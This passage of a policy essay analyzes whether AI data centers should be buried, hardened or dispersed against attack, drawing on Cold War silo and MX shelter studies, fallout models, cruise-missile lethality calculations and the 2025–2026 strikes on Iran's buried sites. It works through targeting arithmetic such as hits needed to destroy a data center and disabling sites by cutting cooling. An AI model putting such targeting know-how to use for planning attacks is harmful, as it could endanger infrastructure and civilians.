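
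Sébastien Philippe, who led the China study, later used detailed weather records to model an attack on the 450 silos the United States has today. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* presents his results for an 800 kt warhead on each silo, simulated for every day of 2021. If people sheltered for four days, acute radiation sickness would kill 1.4 million on average, ranging from about 340,000 for an attack on July 1 to about 4.6 million for one on December 2. Columbia University's *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, the project's website, says that any dose above 0.1 Gy, about a fortieth of the dose that kills half of those exposed, would significantly increase cancers.

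For China, Philippe and Stepanov assumed two 300 kt surface bursts on each of 270 silos in three fields. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reported that China was still developing these fields in early 2025. The simulated attack killed an average of 4.6 million people in China with sheltering and 18 million without it. On the worst day, almost 14 million died even with sheltering. About 70 percent of the average deaths came from the Ordos field, which is about 700 kilometers west of Beijing and often upwind of it.

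| Attack | Warheads per silo | Total yield | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US silos, 1974 estimate | one of 1 Mt | 1,054 Mt | 0.8 million |
| US silos, 1975 estimate | two of 550 kt | about 1,160 Mt | 5.6 million |
| US silos, 2023 estimate | one of 800 kt | 360 Mt | 1.4 million on average |
| Chinese silos, 2023 estimate | two of 300 kt | 162 Mt | 4.6 million on average |

The modeled attack on China used less than half the yield of the recent American case and killed more than three times as many people. The two models count radiation over different periods, two weeks for China and four days for the United States, but the main reason for the difference is probably that many more people live downwind of the Chinese silos. Building a data center in a remote place therefore doesn't necessarily protect civilians. An attack on a site 700 kilometers from a large city can still endanger the city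 if the wind usually blows toward it.

New burst-height fuzes would only partly reduce the harm. Philippe and Stepanov calculate that a warhead exploding close enough to destroy a 10,000 psi silo produces between a quarter and all of the fallout of a ground burst, and about half on average. They add that planners might still set the second warhead to explode on the ground because the first could change the terrain around the silo.

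### Three sites compared

The effect of protection on civilians is easiest to see by attacking three otherwise identical sites: an unprotected data center on the surface, one hardened to 2,000 psi, and one in a tunnel 300 meters down. (The unprotected site wouldn't need a nuclear weapon at all, but using one makes the comparison fair.)

At Hiroshima, the fire burned out a circle about 2 kilometers in radius. If, as a rough rule, that radius grows as the cube root of the yield, a 100 kt air burst burns about 45 square kilometers, and a surface burst somewhat less. For fallout, the National Research Council gives a rough figure of 2.6 square kilometers per kiloton for the area where a person who stays outdoors for the first day has at least an even chance of dying.

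| Site | Weapon | Area burned | Area of lethal fallout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 100 kt, high air burst | about 45 sq km | almost none if dry |
| 2,000 psi | 100 kt, surface burst | under 45 sq km | 260 sq km |
| 300 meters down | 1 Mt penetrator | under 210 sq km | 2,600 sq km |

The yield is the same in the first two rows because a 100 kt warhead with a CEP of 100 meters already has a good chance of destroying a 2,000 psi target. Only the burst height changes, and the lower burst creates 260 square kilometers of lethal fallout where there was almost none. Burying the target 300 meters deep raises the yield to 1 Mt and adds another 2,340 square kilometers. This is the larger increase, but the higher yield causes it only because the burst is already low. A 1 Mt weapon exploded above 870 meters in dry weather would burn a larger area than the 100 kt weapon and still produce almost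 no local fallout.

An attacker without a penetrator would need a surface burst of 15 to 25 Mt to reach the tunnel. By the same rule, even 15 Mt would make 39,000 square kilometers lethal, more than twice the area that the 15 Mt Bravo test substantially contaminated. The rule evidently overstates the danger at very high yields, though the true area could still be many thousands of square kilometers. It also does not adjust for energy from fusion. If fusion supplied half the energy, the areas in the table might be about half as large.

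Hardening the vaults to only 500 psi would leave the attack in the first row, with almost no local fallout, because an accurate 100 kt warhead can destroy them while bursting high enough to avoid it. Fallout starts to increase when the vaults are so hard that the warhead must burst lower to destroy them.

### Less fallout does not always mean fewer deaths

Air bursts over cities kill by blast and fire. The National Research Council estimates that about 68,000 of 250,000 people died in Hiroshima and 38,000 of 170,000 in Nagasaki, with no local fallout in either city.

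Larger air bursts could kill far more people. Daugherty and colleagues also modeled 1 Mt air bursts over the centers of the 100 largest American urban areas. The estimated death toll depends on how far the fires spread. The standard method scales up the casualties at Hiroshima according to blast pressure, while a newer one assumes that a megaton explosion would start a single enormous fire from which few people near the center could escape. The newer method gives 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths, up to a total of 56 million. That is well above the highest estimate for the attack they modeled on American nuclear forces, which used nearly 30 times as many warheads, many of them exploding on the ground.

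They ran the same number of air bursts against military factories and found almost as many deaths, because most of the factories were in major urban areas. The location of a data center could matter in the same way. In the three-site comparison, the 100 kt air burst burned about 45 square kilometers. At 5,000 people per square kilometer, a plausible density for a city, that area would hold about 225,000 people. The surface burst on the 2,000 psi site would put about 26,000 people in the zone of lethal fallout if that zone lay in countryside with 100 people per square kilometer.

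Moving compute from a city to a remote mountain could therefore reduce deaths even if the attacker responded with a larger and dirtier weapon. The council's estimates support this, although they vary widely. At Target A, blast and heat alone from a weapon with about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb would cause about 200,000 casualties. A 300 kt penetrator on remote Target B would kill 20,000 to 90,000 people in the middle half of wind conditions, but 800,000 in the worst wind.

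## Dispersal: more sites and more warheads

The fallout comparisons so far have mostly involved one site at a time. If an owner spreads the same chips over ten sites, and destroying each site takes a ground-level explosion, the fallout grows with the number of sites.

### How many warheads a set of sites requires

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

Warheads needed = aim points × warheads per aim point

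An aim point is a spot that needs its own explosion. A sprawling data center might contain several, while two buildings close together might share one.

Planners commonly assumed two warheads per silo, because missiles fail and warheads miss. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) gives a single Soviet warhead an 85 percent chance of arriving and destroying a missile shelter. At that rate, one warhead per shelter leaves 15 percent of the shelters intact, two leave about 2 percent and three leave less than half a percent. A third warhead is rarely worth its cost, though a second often is. Harder targets need more warheads for the same result. An American Minuteman warhead had about a 66 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 5,000 psi, so two had an 88 percent chance if their failures were independent.

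Putting several warheads on each missile changed which side gained from an attack on silos. If each missile carries one warhead and destroying a silo takes two, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can use one missile to destroy five, along with their fifty warheads. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2021) describes the usual conclusion that such missiles tempt each side to strike first and to launch early for fear of losing them.

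### When warheads destroy one another

Two warheads aimed at one silo can interfere with each other, an effect analysts call fratricide. Neutrons from the first explosion can spoil the nuclear material in a warhead close behind it. A warhead arriving a little later has to pass through the fireball, which can push it off course, and then through dust and debris. The attacker has to make the warheads explode almost together or wait for the dust and debris to clear.

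In the early 1980s the United States considered using this effect as a defense. Under a plan called dense pack, it would have built extremely hard silos so close together that the Soviet Union could not attack them all at once. Surviving missiles would have launched between the waves of warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment also describes "dust defense," in which a country buries nuclear weapons near its own silos and detonates them when an attack is on the way, raising dust that would destroy the incoming warheads. The office had little doubt that this would work but expected the public to object to planned nuclear explosions on American soil.

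Fratricide would protect data centers much less, because they have nothing to launch while the attacker waits. An attacker could send one weapon to each of 100 sites, look at satellite photographs, and strike again only where the first weapon had failed. With an 85 percent success rate, it would need about 118 weapons on average instead of 200. This works best against buildings on the surface, because the damage to a deep bunker such as Fordo is hard to see.

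### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

The United States drew up the most detailed dispersal plan, which was meant to protect its ten-warhead MX missiles. Two Soviet warheads could destroy an MX in an ordinary silo, along with all ten of its warheads. In 1979 the Carter administration chose to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart, and a giant truck would move the missile and 22 decoys among them. To be sure of destroying one missile, the Soviet Union would have to attack all 23 shelters, using 23 warheads to destroy ten.

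The shelters only had to survive explosions at neighboring shelters, not a direct hit, so they could be much weaker than silos. The missiles' protection depended on decoys that were indistinguishable from them. The Air Force designed a decoy with the same weight as the missile and its launcher (500,000 pounds), the same center of gravity and a matching magnetic field. It also had to account for heat, vibration, chemical vapors and radiation from the warheads. If the Soviet Union found one reliable difference, 200 warheads might be enough to attack the whole force.

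Even perfect decoys would fail if the attacker had enough warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated how many shelters would leave 100 missiles intact. With one missile for every 23 shelters, 2,300 shelters had to survive, and each attacking warhead would destroy 0.85 of a shelter on average:

Shelters needed = 2,300 + 0.85 × attacking warheads

| Soviet warheads aimed at the MX | Shelters | Missiles | Cost in 1980 dollars |
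|---|---|---|---|
| about 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 (projected for 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 (projected for 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | $82.6 billion |

The costs include ten years of operation. Each additional Soviet warhead would therefore have cost the United States a little over $4 million. The office thought the Soviet Union could reach these numbers with no more effort than it had put into its missiles in the 1970s. The Soviet Union might instead have spent the money protecting its own missiles, which the MX would threaten. The United States would have had to choose the faster construction rate by 1983 or 1984, probably before it knew which course the Soviet Union had taken.

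A hidden missile defense could have increased the number of warheads needed for an attack without adding more shelters. Each cluster would contain a concealed unit programmed to intercept the first warhead approaching the real missile. Because the Soviet Union would not know which shelter held the missile, it would have to send two warheads to each shelter, or 46 for every missile. But the defense unit would have to look exactly like both the missile and the decoys, and keep working close to nuclear explosions.

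### What the shelters would have done to fallout

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that fallout from a 1 Mt explosion on each of the 4,600 shelters would kill from under 5 million to more than 20 million people, depending mostly on the wind. Lethal doses might reach 500 to 1,500 nautical miles (roughly 900 to 2,800 kilometers). The underlying calculation left out deaths in rural areas.

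The shelters would have added fewer deaths to a wider attack, presumably because fallout from the other targets would already have reached many of the same people. An attack that also hit existing silos, bomber bases and submarines in port might kill 25 million to 50 million people. The office's estimates of how many of those deaths the shelters would account for ranged from under 1 million to 5 million.

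More shelters could have meant more or less fallout, depending on how the Soviet Union responded. The office considered two responses. Building more missiles with warheads of the same yield would raise radiation doses in proportion. Dividing the payload of existing missiles among more and smaller warheads would probably lower the total dose, because it usually reduces the total yield and because smaller explosions make lower clouds, which carry fallout less far.

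Smaller warheads would have been enough. By Hafemeister's formula for silos, a 250 kt warhead with the accuracy of the 1988 SS-18 has an 83 percent chance of destroying a 600 psi target, the hardness the office used to illustrate its calculations. An attack with 7,000 of these warheads would use 2.6 times as many warheads as an attack with 2,700 warheads of 1 Mt, but its total yield would be about a third lower (1,750 Mt instead of 2,700 Mt).

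The MX plan therefore encouraged more warheads rather than larger ones. A single very large warhead would have been a poor weapon against shelters a mile apart, and a missile carrying one could not have carried ten smaller ones.

### Why the United States dropped the plan

President Reagan canceled the shelters after taking office in 1981. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin, 2019) says the new administration was concerned about keeping the missiles' locations secret, predicting the future size of the Soviet threat, and damaging the environment. Construction would have brought up to 250,000 people to sparsely populated valleys, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that thousands of square miles of rangeland might never recover.

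Dense pack, the replacement, was not built either. Instead, the administration put 50 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos starting in 1986, which left them about as exposed as the missiles they replaced. Because neither plan was carried out, it is not known whether the Soviet Union would have built the extra warheads.

Later plans relied on movement. *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988) reports an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, for 50 MX missiles carried on trains and dispersed over some 200,000 miles of track. The institute estimated that destroying their 500 warheads would take 10,000 Soviet warheads of 1 Mt each. Higher yield is more useful in this kind of attack than in one on known points, because the attacker has to cover an area. The area one warhead covers grows as Y^(2/3), so 2,500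 warheads of 8 Mt could cover the same area as 10,000 of 1 Mt, with twice the total yield. An attacker short of missiles might choose the larger warheads.

### Silo fields that absorb warheads

Supporters of today's American silos make a similar argument about numbers. The United States has 400 missiles in silos, each with one warhead. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* quotes the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that destroying them would take "hundreds of high-yield and accurate warheads," more than any possible enemy except Russia could send. An attack with two warheads per silo would use 800. Some people call the silo fields a nuclear sponge, because warheads that hit silos cannot hit anything else.

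War on the Rocks also describes simulated Russian attacks with one, two or three warheads per silo, and another with more than three. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions, 100 to 200 missiles survived. These results support the claim that an attacker would need many warheads to destroy the silos. They also weaken the case for launching the missiles on warning, since many would survive an attack.

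Scientific American says that fallout from those warheads could expose people in the Midwest and four Canadian provinces to outdoor radiation doses several times the minimum that is certain to kill. It objects that the official environmental impact statement for the new missiles did not discuss this risk. The sponge helps civilians only if the warheads it absorbs would otherwise have hit them. If the attacker builds extra warheads for the silos, or would otherwise have kept existing ones in reserve, the silos add hundreds of ground bursts to the war.

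An attack on China's three new silo fields could also require many warheads. Aiming two at each of the 270 silos in Philippe and Stepanov's model would take 540, more than the United States has on all its silo-based missiles. If China put missiles in only 90 of the silos and the United States could not tell which, it would still need 540 warheads, or six for each missile. It is unclear whether China built the fields for this purpose, but either way, the attack would kill millions of Chinese civilians in the model.

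### A model of strikes on compute

The closest equivalent to the MX calculation for data centers is a 2026 quantitative model that estimates how long the United States or China could delay the other's progress toward superintelligence by destroying compute. It was published as a forum post based on a longer paper, so it deserves less confidence than a study by a government office with access to classified data.

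The author starts with a forecast of the world's AI chips and divides them between countries, giving China about 14 percent now and 9 percent by the time of an attack. The number and size of the targets come from data on existing clusters. A second model estimates how quickly software improves, since better software lets the same chips do more. The author then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country reaches a given level of AI.

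| Strike | What it destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Supply chain only | The leading chip and packaging plants | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both | Data centers and plants together | Little more peak delay, but useful for longer |
| Both, continued | The same, plus 90 percent of new compute each month | The greatest delay |

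Destroying data centers achieves little because each year brings more new compute than the year before. One analysis puts the delay from strikes at very roughly one to five years, and found no case in which an attack during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. To achieve even that delay, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, some of which might need several weapons each.

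The owner can recover much of the loss by pooling what survives. As an illustration, suppose a leading AI company has 20 percent of its country's compute and spends 60 percent of that on research, so its research uses 12 percent of the national total. An attack then destroys 80 percent of the country's compute, and the government gives the company 90 percent of the remainder to use only for research. The company's research now has 18 percent of the original total, more than before the attack. In the model, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and plants, and can turn a lighter strike into a net gain for the owner.

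Several assumptions make the delays short. One is that the owner keeps building data centers on the original schedule, whatever the cost, although investors might well refuse to fund buildings that are repeatedly bombed. Pooling chips would also be harder than counting them implies, because scattered sites lose efficiency when they train one model together. The estimate also depends on software continuing to improve rapidly with fewer chips for experiments.

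If the model is roughly right, an attacker causes more delay by destroying chip factories than by destroying data centers. That reduces the pressure toward heavier weapons as long as the factories stay unprotected. But in the model, the last few percent of compute also matter more than the first few, so an attacker that had already destroyed 90 percent would have a stronger reason to attack whatever the owner had buried.

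### Full sites and empty shelters

Every weapon that hits a dispersed data center destroys some compute, whereas 22 of every 23 warheads fired at the MX shelters would have destroyed a decoy. At the per-megawatt price of the first phase in the UAE, a 10 MW site would cost about $300 million, which would justify using many cruise missiles at a couple of million dollars each.

Empty data centers would make poor decoys because they would have to match the power use and heat of real ones. An MX shelter used only 10 to 20 kilowatts, so a small dummy load could imitate an occupied shelter. A decoy for a 10 MW data center would have to draw 10 MW, and 22 decoys would waste 220 MW that the owner might as well use to run chips.

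Software is easier to hide, because an owner with many similar data centers could move an important project among them without moving any hardware. An attacker who wanted to stop the project but could not locate it would have to hit all of them. Moving projects this way is closer to the MX plan than dispersal alone, and it would make targets of data centers that do only ordinary commercial work.

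### When dispersal adds fallout

Dispersal multiplies the fallout that an attack on one site would cause. The next table is based on two weapons per site and the National Research Council's rough figure of 2.6 square kilometers of lethal fallout per kiloton.

| Each site | Each weapon | Lethal fallout, one site | Lethal fallout, ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 100 kt, high air burst | almost none if dry | almost none if dry |
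| 2,000 psi | 100 kt, surface burst | 520 sq km | 5,200 sq km |
| 300 meters down | 1 Mt penetrator | 5,200 sq km | 52,000 sq km |

As in the three-site comparison, the rule probably overstates the areas for the deep sites. The areas for ten sites would also overlap if the sites were close together or in line with the wind. Even so, ten unprotected sites should produce hardly more local fallout than one, while ten bunkers could produce about ten times as much as one bunker.

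If the dispersed data centers are unprotected, an attacker may need only more conventional strikes to destroy them. An attacker who used nuclear weapons anyway, perhaps to hit every site within minutes, would need only small air bursts, though these could still kill enormous numbers of people in cities.

Dispersing sites over only a short distance can favor a larger weapon. Scaling Hafemeister's figure for a 9 Mt explosion suggests that a 1 Mt surface burst produces 5 psi, enough to wreck an ordinary building, out to about 4 kilometers, and a 100 kt burst does so out to about 1.8 kilometers. One 1 Mt warhead exploding midway between two data centers 5 kilometers apart could therefore destroy both, while an attacker using 100 kt warheads would need two. Those two warheads would have a combined yield one-fifth that of the larger one, so the larger warhead makes sense mainly for an attacker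 with few missiles. Separating the sites by 10 kilometers or more removes that advantage.

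## Attacking a protected site without a larger nuclear weapon

The calculations so far mostly assume that an attacker whose weapon can no longer destroy the site will look for a nuclear weapon that can. The attacker could instead use precise conventional weapons, hit one point repeatedly, cut off what the site depends on, or sabotage it from within. This is the most serious objection to the claim, because if these methods work, the fourth link in the argument fails even when the first three hold.

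### Cruise missiles against silos

Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, calculated whether ordinary cruise missiles could destroy a missile in its silo. He starts from the premise that a nuclear explosion usually destroys the missile by shaking the silo rather than crushing it. The blast wave runs along the surface and shakes the ground, the silo moves with the ground, and the missile inside hits the wall. To prevent this, engineers leave a gap around the missile and hang it on shock absorbers. American silos are rated at 2,000 psi more because of the limits of this arrangement than because of the strength of the concrete.

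A conventional explosion on the surface can't do the same damage, because its pressure pulse is too short. An explosion under the ground beside the silo pushes the soil directly. The design of the shock absorbers is secret, so Snyder could not calculate how much shaking a missile survives. He got around this by comparing two explosions. He took a nuclear surface burst just strong enough to destroy the missile, estimated how violently it shakes the ground along the silo's length, and worked out how close a buried conventional explosion must be to shake it as violently on average. His measure of shaking was

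v = √(a × d)

where a is the peak sideways acceleration of the ground and d the peak sideways displacement. The result, v, is roughly the ground's peak speed.

For a Tomahawk, a long-range American cruise missile, the answer is about 6 meters from the wall of a 1,500 psi silo. Adding the silo's own radius gives a lethal radius, R, of 8.9 meters. The chance of success is then

Chance = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

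With a CEP of 3 meters, that comes to 99.8 percent. The table also covers a nuclear warhead and the JASSM, an air-launched missile with about a quarter of the explosive power.

| Weapon | 1,500 psi silo | 2,000 psi silo | 2,000 psi silo, least favorable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 99.8 percent | 98 percent | 59 percent |
| JASSM | 92 percent | 74 percent | 35 percent |
| 90 kt submarine warhead | 89 percent | 84 percent | not calculated |

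Snyder describes the chance of destroying a silo with conventional weapons as typically well above 90 percent and concludes that they could take over the job from nuclear weapons. His comparison somewhat understates the nuclear warhead's effectiveness, because his 84 percent figure for it is close to the one for the Navy's old fuze, and the new fuze raises the chance to 99 percent.

The results depend most on accuracy. The US government says its precision weapons have a CEP below 3 meters, but it is unclear whether cruise missiles achieve that without satellite navigation. The least favorable case assumes a CEP of 4 meters and weaker effects on the silo. All the figures assume the missile gets past air defenses. For nuclear weapons, the comparison uses measurements from a 1957 test in Nevada, which Snyder extended from 1,000 to 2,000 psi. He also assumes the silo quickly picks up the speed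 of the surrounding ground, and recommends a detailed computer simulation to check this. The journal has since corrected errors in the original article.

Sanchez (2025) comes closest to a reply, and agrees with him. *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* found that conventional hypersonic weapons would be about as effective against silos as nuclear missiles, if they are as accurate as their designers intend. Neither study tested a weapon on a real silo.

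Cruise missiles are slow, so a country that detects an attack on its silos might launch its missiles before they are hit. This drawback doesn't apply to data centers, which have no missiles to launch, but data centers are much larger than silos. A lethal radius of 8.9 meters covers about 250 square meters, so destroying the 30,000 square meters of racks in a gigawatt data center would take around 120 hits. At a couple of million dollars per missile, that would cost about $240 million, less than 1 percent of the price of the first phase in the UAE. Racks may tolerate more or less shaking than a missile does, so the number of hits needed could be quite different.

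An owner could add rock layers or other barriers to stop a missile before it enters the ground, or rely on air defenses. Even so, an attacker with enough accurate cruise missiles would have little reason to use a nuclear weapon against vaults near the surface. Snyder doubts that Russia or China has enough suitable missiles to threaten all the American silos, though he expects they eventually will.

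### Why depth defeats conventional bombs

Sites deep in rock are harder to attack with conventional weapons. The National Research Council concluded in 2005 that conventional penetrators could not reach many of the more important buried targets, and that only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy them.

A conventional bomb has to get almost all the way to the chamber because its explosion doesn't reach far through rock. The heaviest conventional penetrator, the American GBU-57, weighs 13.6 metric tons. Most of that is steel, but even if all of it were explosive as powerful as TNT, the bomb would release about 1/22,000 of the energy of a 300 kt weapon. By a rough calculation using the cube-root rule, its reach through rock would be about 28 times shorter. The 300 kt penetrator's limit of 200 meters would shrink to about 7 meters, or perhaps 10 because a conventional bomb can explode deep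 enough to put more of its energy into the rock.

Rock usually stops a penetrator before it reaches its target. In one of the council's calculations, a penetrator that would travel 100 meters through silty clay gets only 30 meters into weak rock, far short of most deep bunkers.

An attacker can try to reach deeper by dropping several bombs on the same point, which works better with conventional penetrators than with nuclear weapons. Two nuclear weapons reach only a little deeper than one, but a second conventional penetrator can, in the best case, start from the bottom of the first one's hole. In practice, rubble fills the hole, and each bomb has to land within a few meters of the last. The attacker also needs enough of these heavy bombs, and aircraft that can carry them and survive over the target.

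### Fordow in June 2025

The United States attacked Fordow, a buried Iranian uranium enrichment plant, with conventional bombs on June 21, 2025. Reader Supported News' *US Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites Only Set Back Program by Months* gives the plant's reported depth as 45 to 90 meters, in mostly limestone and dolomite bedrock. B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s on Iran's nuclear sites, with Fordow as the main target, in the bomb's first operational use. The National's *War of words rages over Iran nuclear damage reports* (2025) reports a Washington think tank's view that the six entry craters at Fordow lay above two weak points and that the bombs would have exploded inside.

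American officials disagreed about the result. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters the next day that he believed the attack had destroyed Fordow's capabilities. European Security & Defence (2025) reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would not give an opinion at the same briefing because the damage assessment wasn't finished. According to Fortune (2025), an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that leaked days later concluded that the entrance had collapsed and infrastructure was damaged, but the underground structure had survived. Intelligence officials had warned of that outcome before the attack. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong."

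Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program as a whole ranged from months to many years. Most of these estimates appear in the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment | A few months' delay |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear inspectors | Iran could enrich uranium again within months |
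| Pentagon, July 2 | One to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Years to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years' delay in building nuclear weapons |

Some of these officials had political reasons to claim success, but they were also measuring different things. Iran could resume enrichment at one site long before it rebuilt Fordow. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts tend to estimate the time Iran would need to build a weapon that a missile could deliver, while Israeli analysts estimate the time to a crude device. A scholar of intelligence writing for American University (2025) was not surprised by the dispute, because military and intelligence officials had also argued over bomb damage in earlier wars.

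In the days before the attack, press reports said defense officials had heard in a briefing that destroying Fordow completely would take a nuclear weapon. The reports also said President Trump was not considering using one. The White House disputed the account and expressed confidence in the conventional bombs.

Fordow is a weak test of the National Research Council's finding because, even at 90 meters, it is shallower than most of the bunkers that concerned the council. The attack may have succeeded, but the result was in doubt even though conventional bombs should have had some of their best chances at that depth.

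### Pickaxe Mountain and the 2026 war

Iran was already digging another site at Pickaxe Mountain, less than two miles from the enrichment plant at Natanz. Outside analysts generally believe its tunnels are deeper than Fordow's. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, according to Israeli intelligence, Iran moved thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, there in the fall of 2025. This suggests that owners put more into a bunker they trust, which gives an attacker more reason to destroy it. Similarly, Senator Markwayne Mullin said in the Washington Free Beacon's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief* that American intelligence believed Iran had stored more uranium at Fordow because Iran thought the site was impenetrable.

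When the war began in February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Natanz again but did not strike Pickaxe. In *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, Ben-Yishai (2026) wrote in July that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, new stocks of American bunker-busting bombs and planning accurate to within meters. Trump threatened that month to strike the site "right near the front door." A strike at the entrance might seal the tunnels or cut off the people inside, but it would not destroy the chambers.

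CNN reported that construction at the site sped up during the war, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site*. According to the same report, a Pentagon official signed a $1.2 million emergency contract four days before the war to repair an underground test facility in New Mexico for a live-fire test of classified capabilities. Three sources linked the test to Iran's deepest sites. Trevithick (2026), in *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*, treats the work as a sign that an attack might be coming. In mid-September, Al-Batati (2026) was still asking, *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*

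Over the past two decades, deeper digging has led to heavier conventional weapons more clearly than to nuclear ones. The United States gave up the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator in 2005 and later fielded the GBU-57, which weighs five times as much as the nuclear penetrator that the National Research Council had considered. The Arms Control Association reports that South Korea, which faces North Korea's bunkers, has displayed the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile that carries a large conventional warhead for hardened targets. The United States had used neither kind of weapon against Pickaxe by September 2026, and nobody has said publicly what the New Mexico test involved.

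Most of these cases come from the United States, which had unusual advantages. It has stealth bombers, could fly them over Iran, and had time to wait. For a nuclear-armed state without such bombers, or one that believed it had only weeks to act, a nuclear missile might be the only available weapon that could reach a deep site.

### Functional defeat

Functional defeat avoids the problems of hardness and depth because the attacker does not attack the protected core. It was part of the campaign against Fordow, where Israel followed the American attack with strikes that blocked the entrances and exits, according to the Free Beacon. Al Jazeera's *US didn’t destroy Iran’s nuclear programme* describes reports of serious damage to the plant's electrical system and says it was unclear how long Iran would need to regain access and make repairs.

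The weakness of this approach is that the owner can make repairs. Enriched uranium doesn't spoil in a blocked tunnel, and Iran could dig it out. A stoppage does more harm to a data center, which is useful only while it runs. If an attacker could reach the cooling units and substations of a deeply buried data center, they could put it out of service for months, as the drones did to the AWS sites in the Gulf.

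The exception would be a data center that is deep, sealed and able to supply its own power, but a large site could not stay sealed for long because it has to get rid of its heat. Even a reservoir of a million cubic meters would cool a 1 GW site and its buried reactor for only about 12 hours, so an attacker that kept the outlets closed would not have to wait long for the site to overheat.

A 2 MW site with the same reservoir and its own reactor could run for about eight months. Two megawatts would power about 20 racks of AI chips, which could run copies of a finished model but not train a new model of the largest kind. Modest weapons could not stop such a site quickly. Doing so would take the yields calculated for deep bunkers, though the site would hold only a tiny part of the owner's compute.

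### Sabotage and cyberattack

Burying a site does not protect it from malicious software, faulty parts or disloyal employees. In the best-known case, also at Natanz, a program called Stuxnet damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges in an underground hall around 2010 by changing their speed, without a bomb or any risk to people downwind. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

It was also temporary, because Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. An attacker usually has to arrange access long before the attack, and may lose that access once the owner finds the weakness. The attacker may not know whether the attack worked. It also can't easily use the threat to deter anyone, because describing the weakness would help the owner fix it. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on threats of sabotage.

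The Modern War Institute article lists sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes among the dangers to large AI campuses. A data center has more points of entry than an enrichment plant because it needs frequent software changes, a steady supply of parts and usually a connection to its users. The owner could cut these back during a crisis, but the data center would then be less useful. Sabotage could also corrupt a training run without stopping it, and the owner might train a poor model for months before noticing.

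### How long a stoppage has to last

In the debate over nuclear penetrators, the Congressional Research Service asked whether an attacker must destroy a buried target or only disable it, and how long it would have to stay disabled. For data centers, that depends on the attacker's goal.

An attacker that wants to deny an enemy the use of AI during a war of a few weeks only needs to block the site's cooling for that long. To stay ahead in an AI race, it has to keep the site shut until the site no longer matters much. That may not take very long, because owners keep adding new chips elsewhere. Suppose a site holds half of a country's compute, and the country's total, counting the idle chips, doubles every year. After two years the site holds an eighth. Keeping it shut for those two years would achieve most of what destroying it would.

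The attacker would have to keep finding and hitting repairs, which takes a continuing supply of weapons and access to the target. An attacker that could strike only once would have more reason to try to destroy the site.

Checking whether an attack worked should be easier than it was at Fordow. A running gigawatt data center has to release a gigawatt of heat, which satellites can detect. An attacker that can see the heat outlets go cold has less need for extra destructive force to allow for uncertainty about the bunker. However, it could easily miss the heat from a 2 MW site.

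Temporary measures are least adequate for an attacker that fears what the AI system itself might do. If the attacker believes that even 20 racks running one particular model would be a disaster, neither shutting down the other 98 percent of the owner's chips nor causing a stoppage that ends when the owner repairs a pipe solves its problem. It would want to be certain that the machines never run again, and for a site deep in rock, only a large nuclear weapon comes close to providing that certainty. Even then, a copy of the model could survive on a server elsewhere.

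## Whether states should harden data centers or leave them exposed

If burying data centers pushes attackers toward heavier weapons, a government might do better to leave them exposed, so that a rival can disable them with malware or conventional missiles. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), recommends roughly that. Several defense analysts recommend the opposite, and both sides cite the same Cold War history.

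### The case for leaving them exposed

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a government to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) as a threat to its survival. That government would try to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. If everyone knows any such project is easy to disable, nobody gains much by racing ahead.

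The threat works only while data centers are vulnerable. The three authors say that nothing can currently defend a surface data center against hypersonic missiles, which maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and bring total spending to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that protecting a project would slow its research.

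Delay is a stronger argument against hardening than cost. Floor space for a gigawatt of AI racks would cost about $8 billion even at the price per square foot of the bunker once planned a kilometer under Washington. A total in the hundreds of billions would have to be mostly chips and power equipment, which the owner would buy anyway. But if construction took several extra years, the owner could lose the race, and rivals would have time to notice the project.

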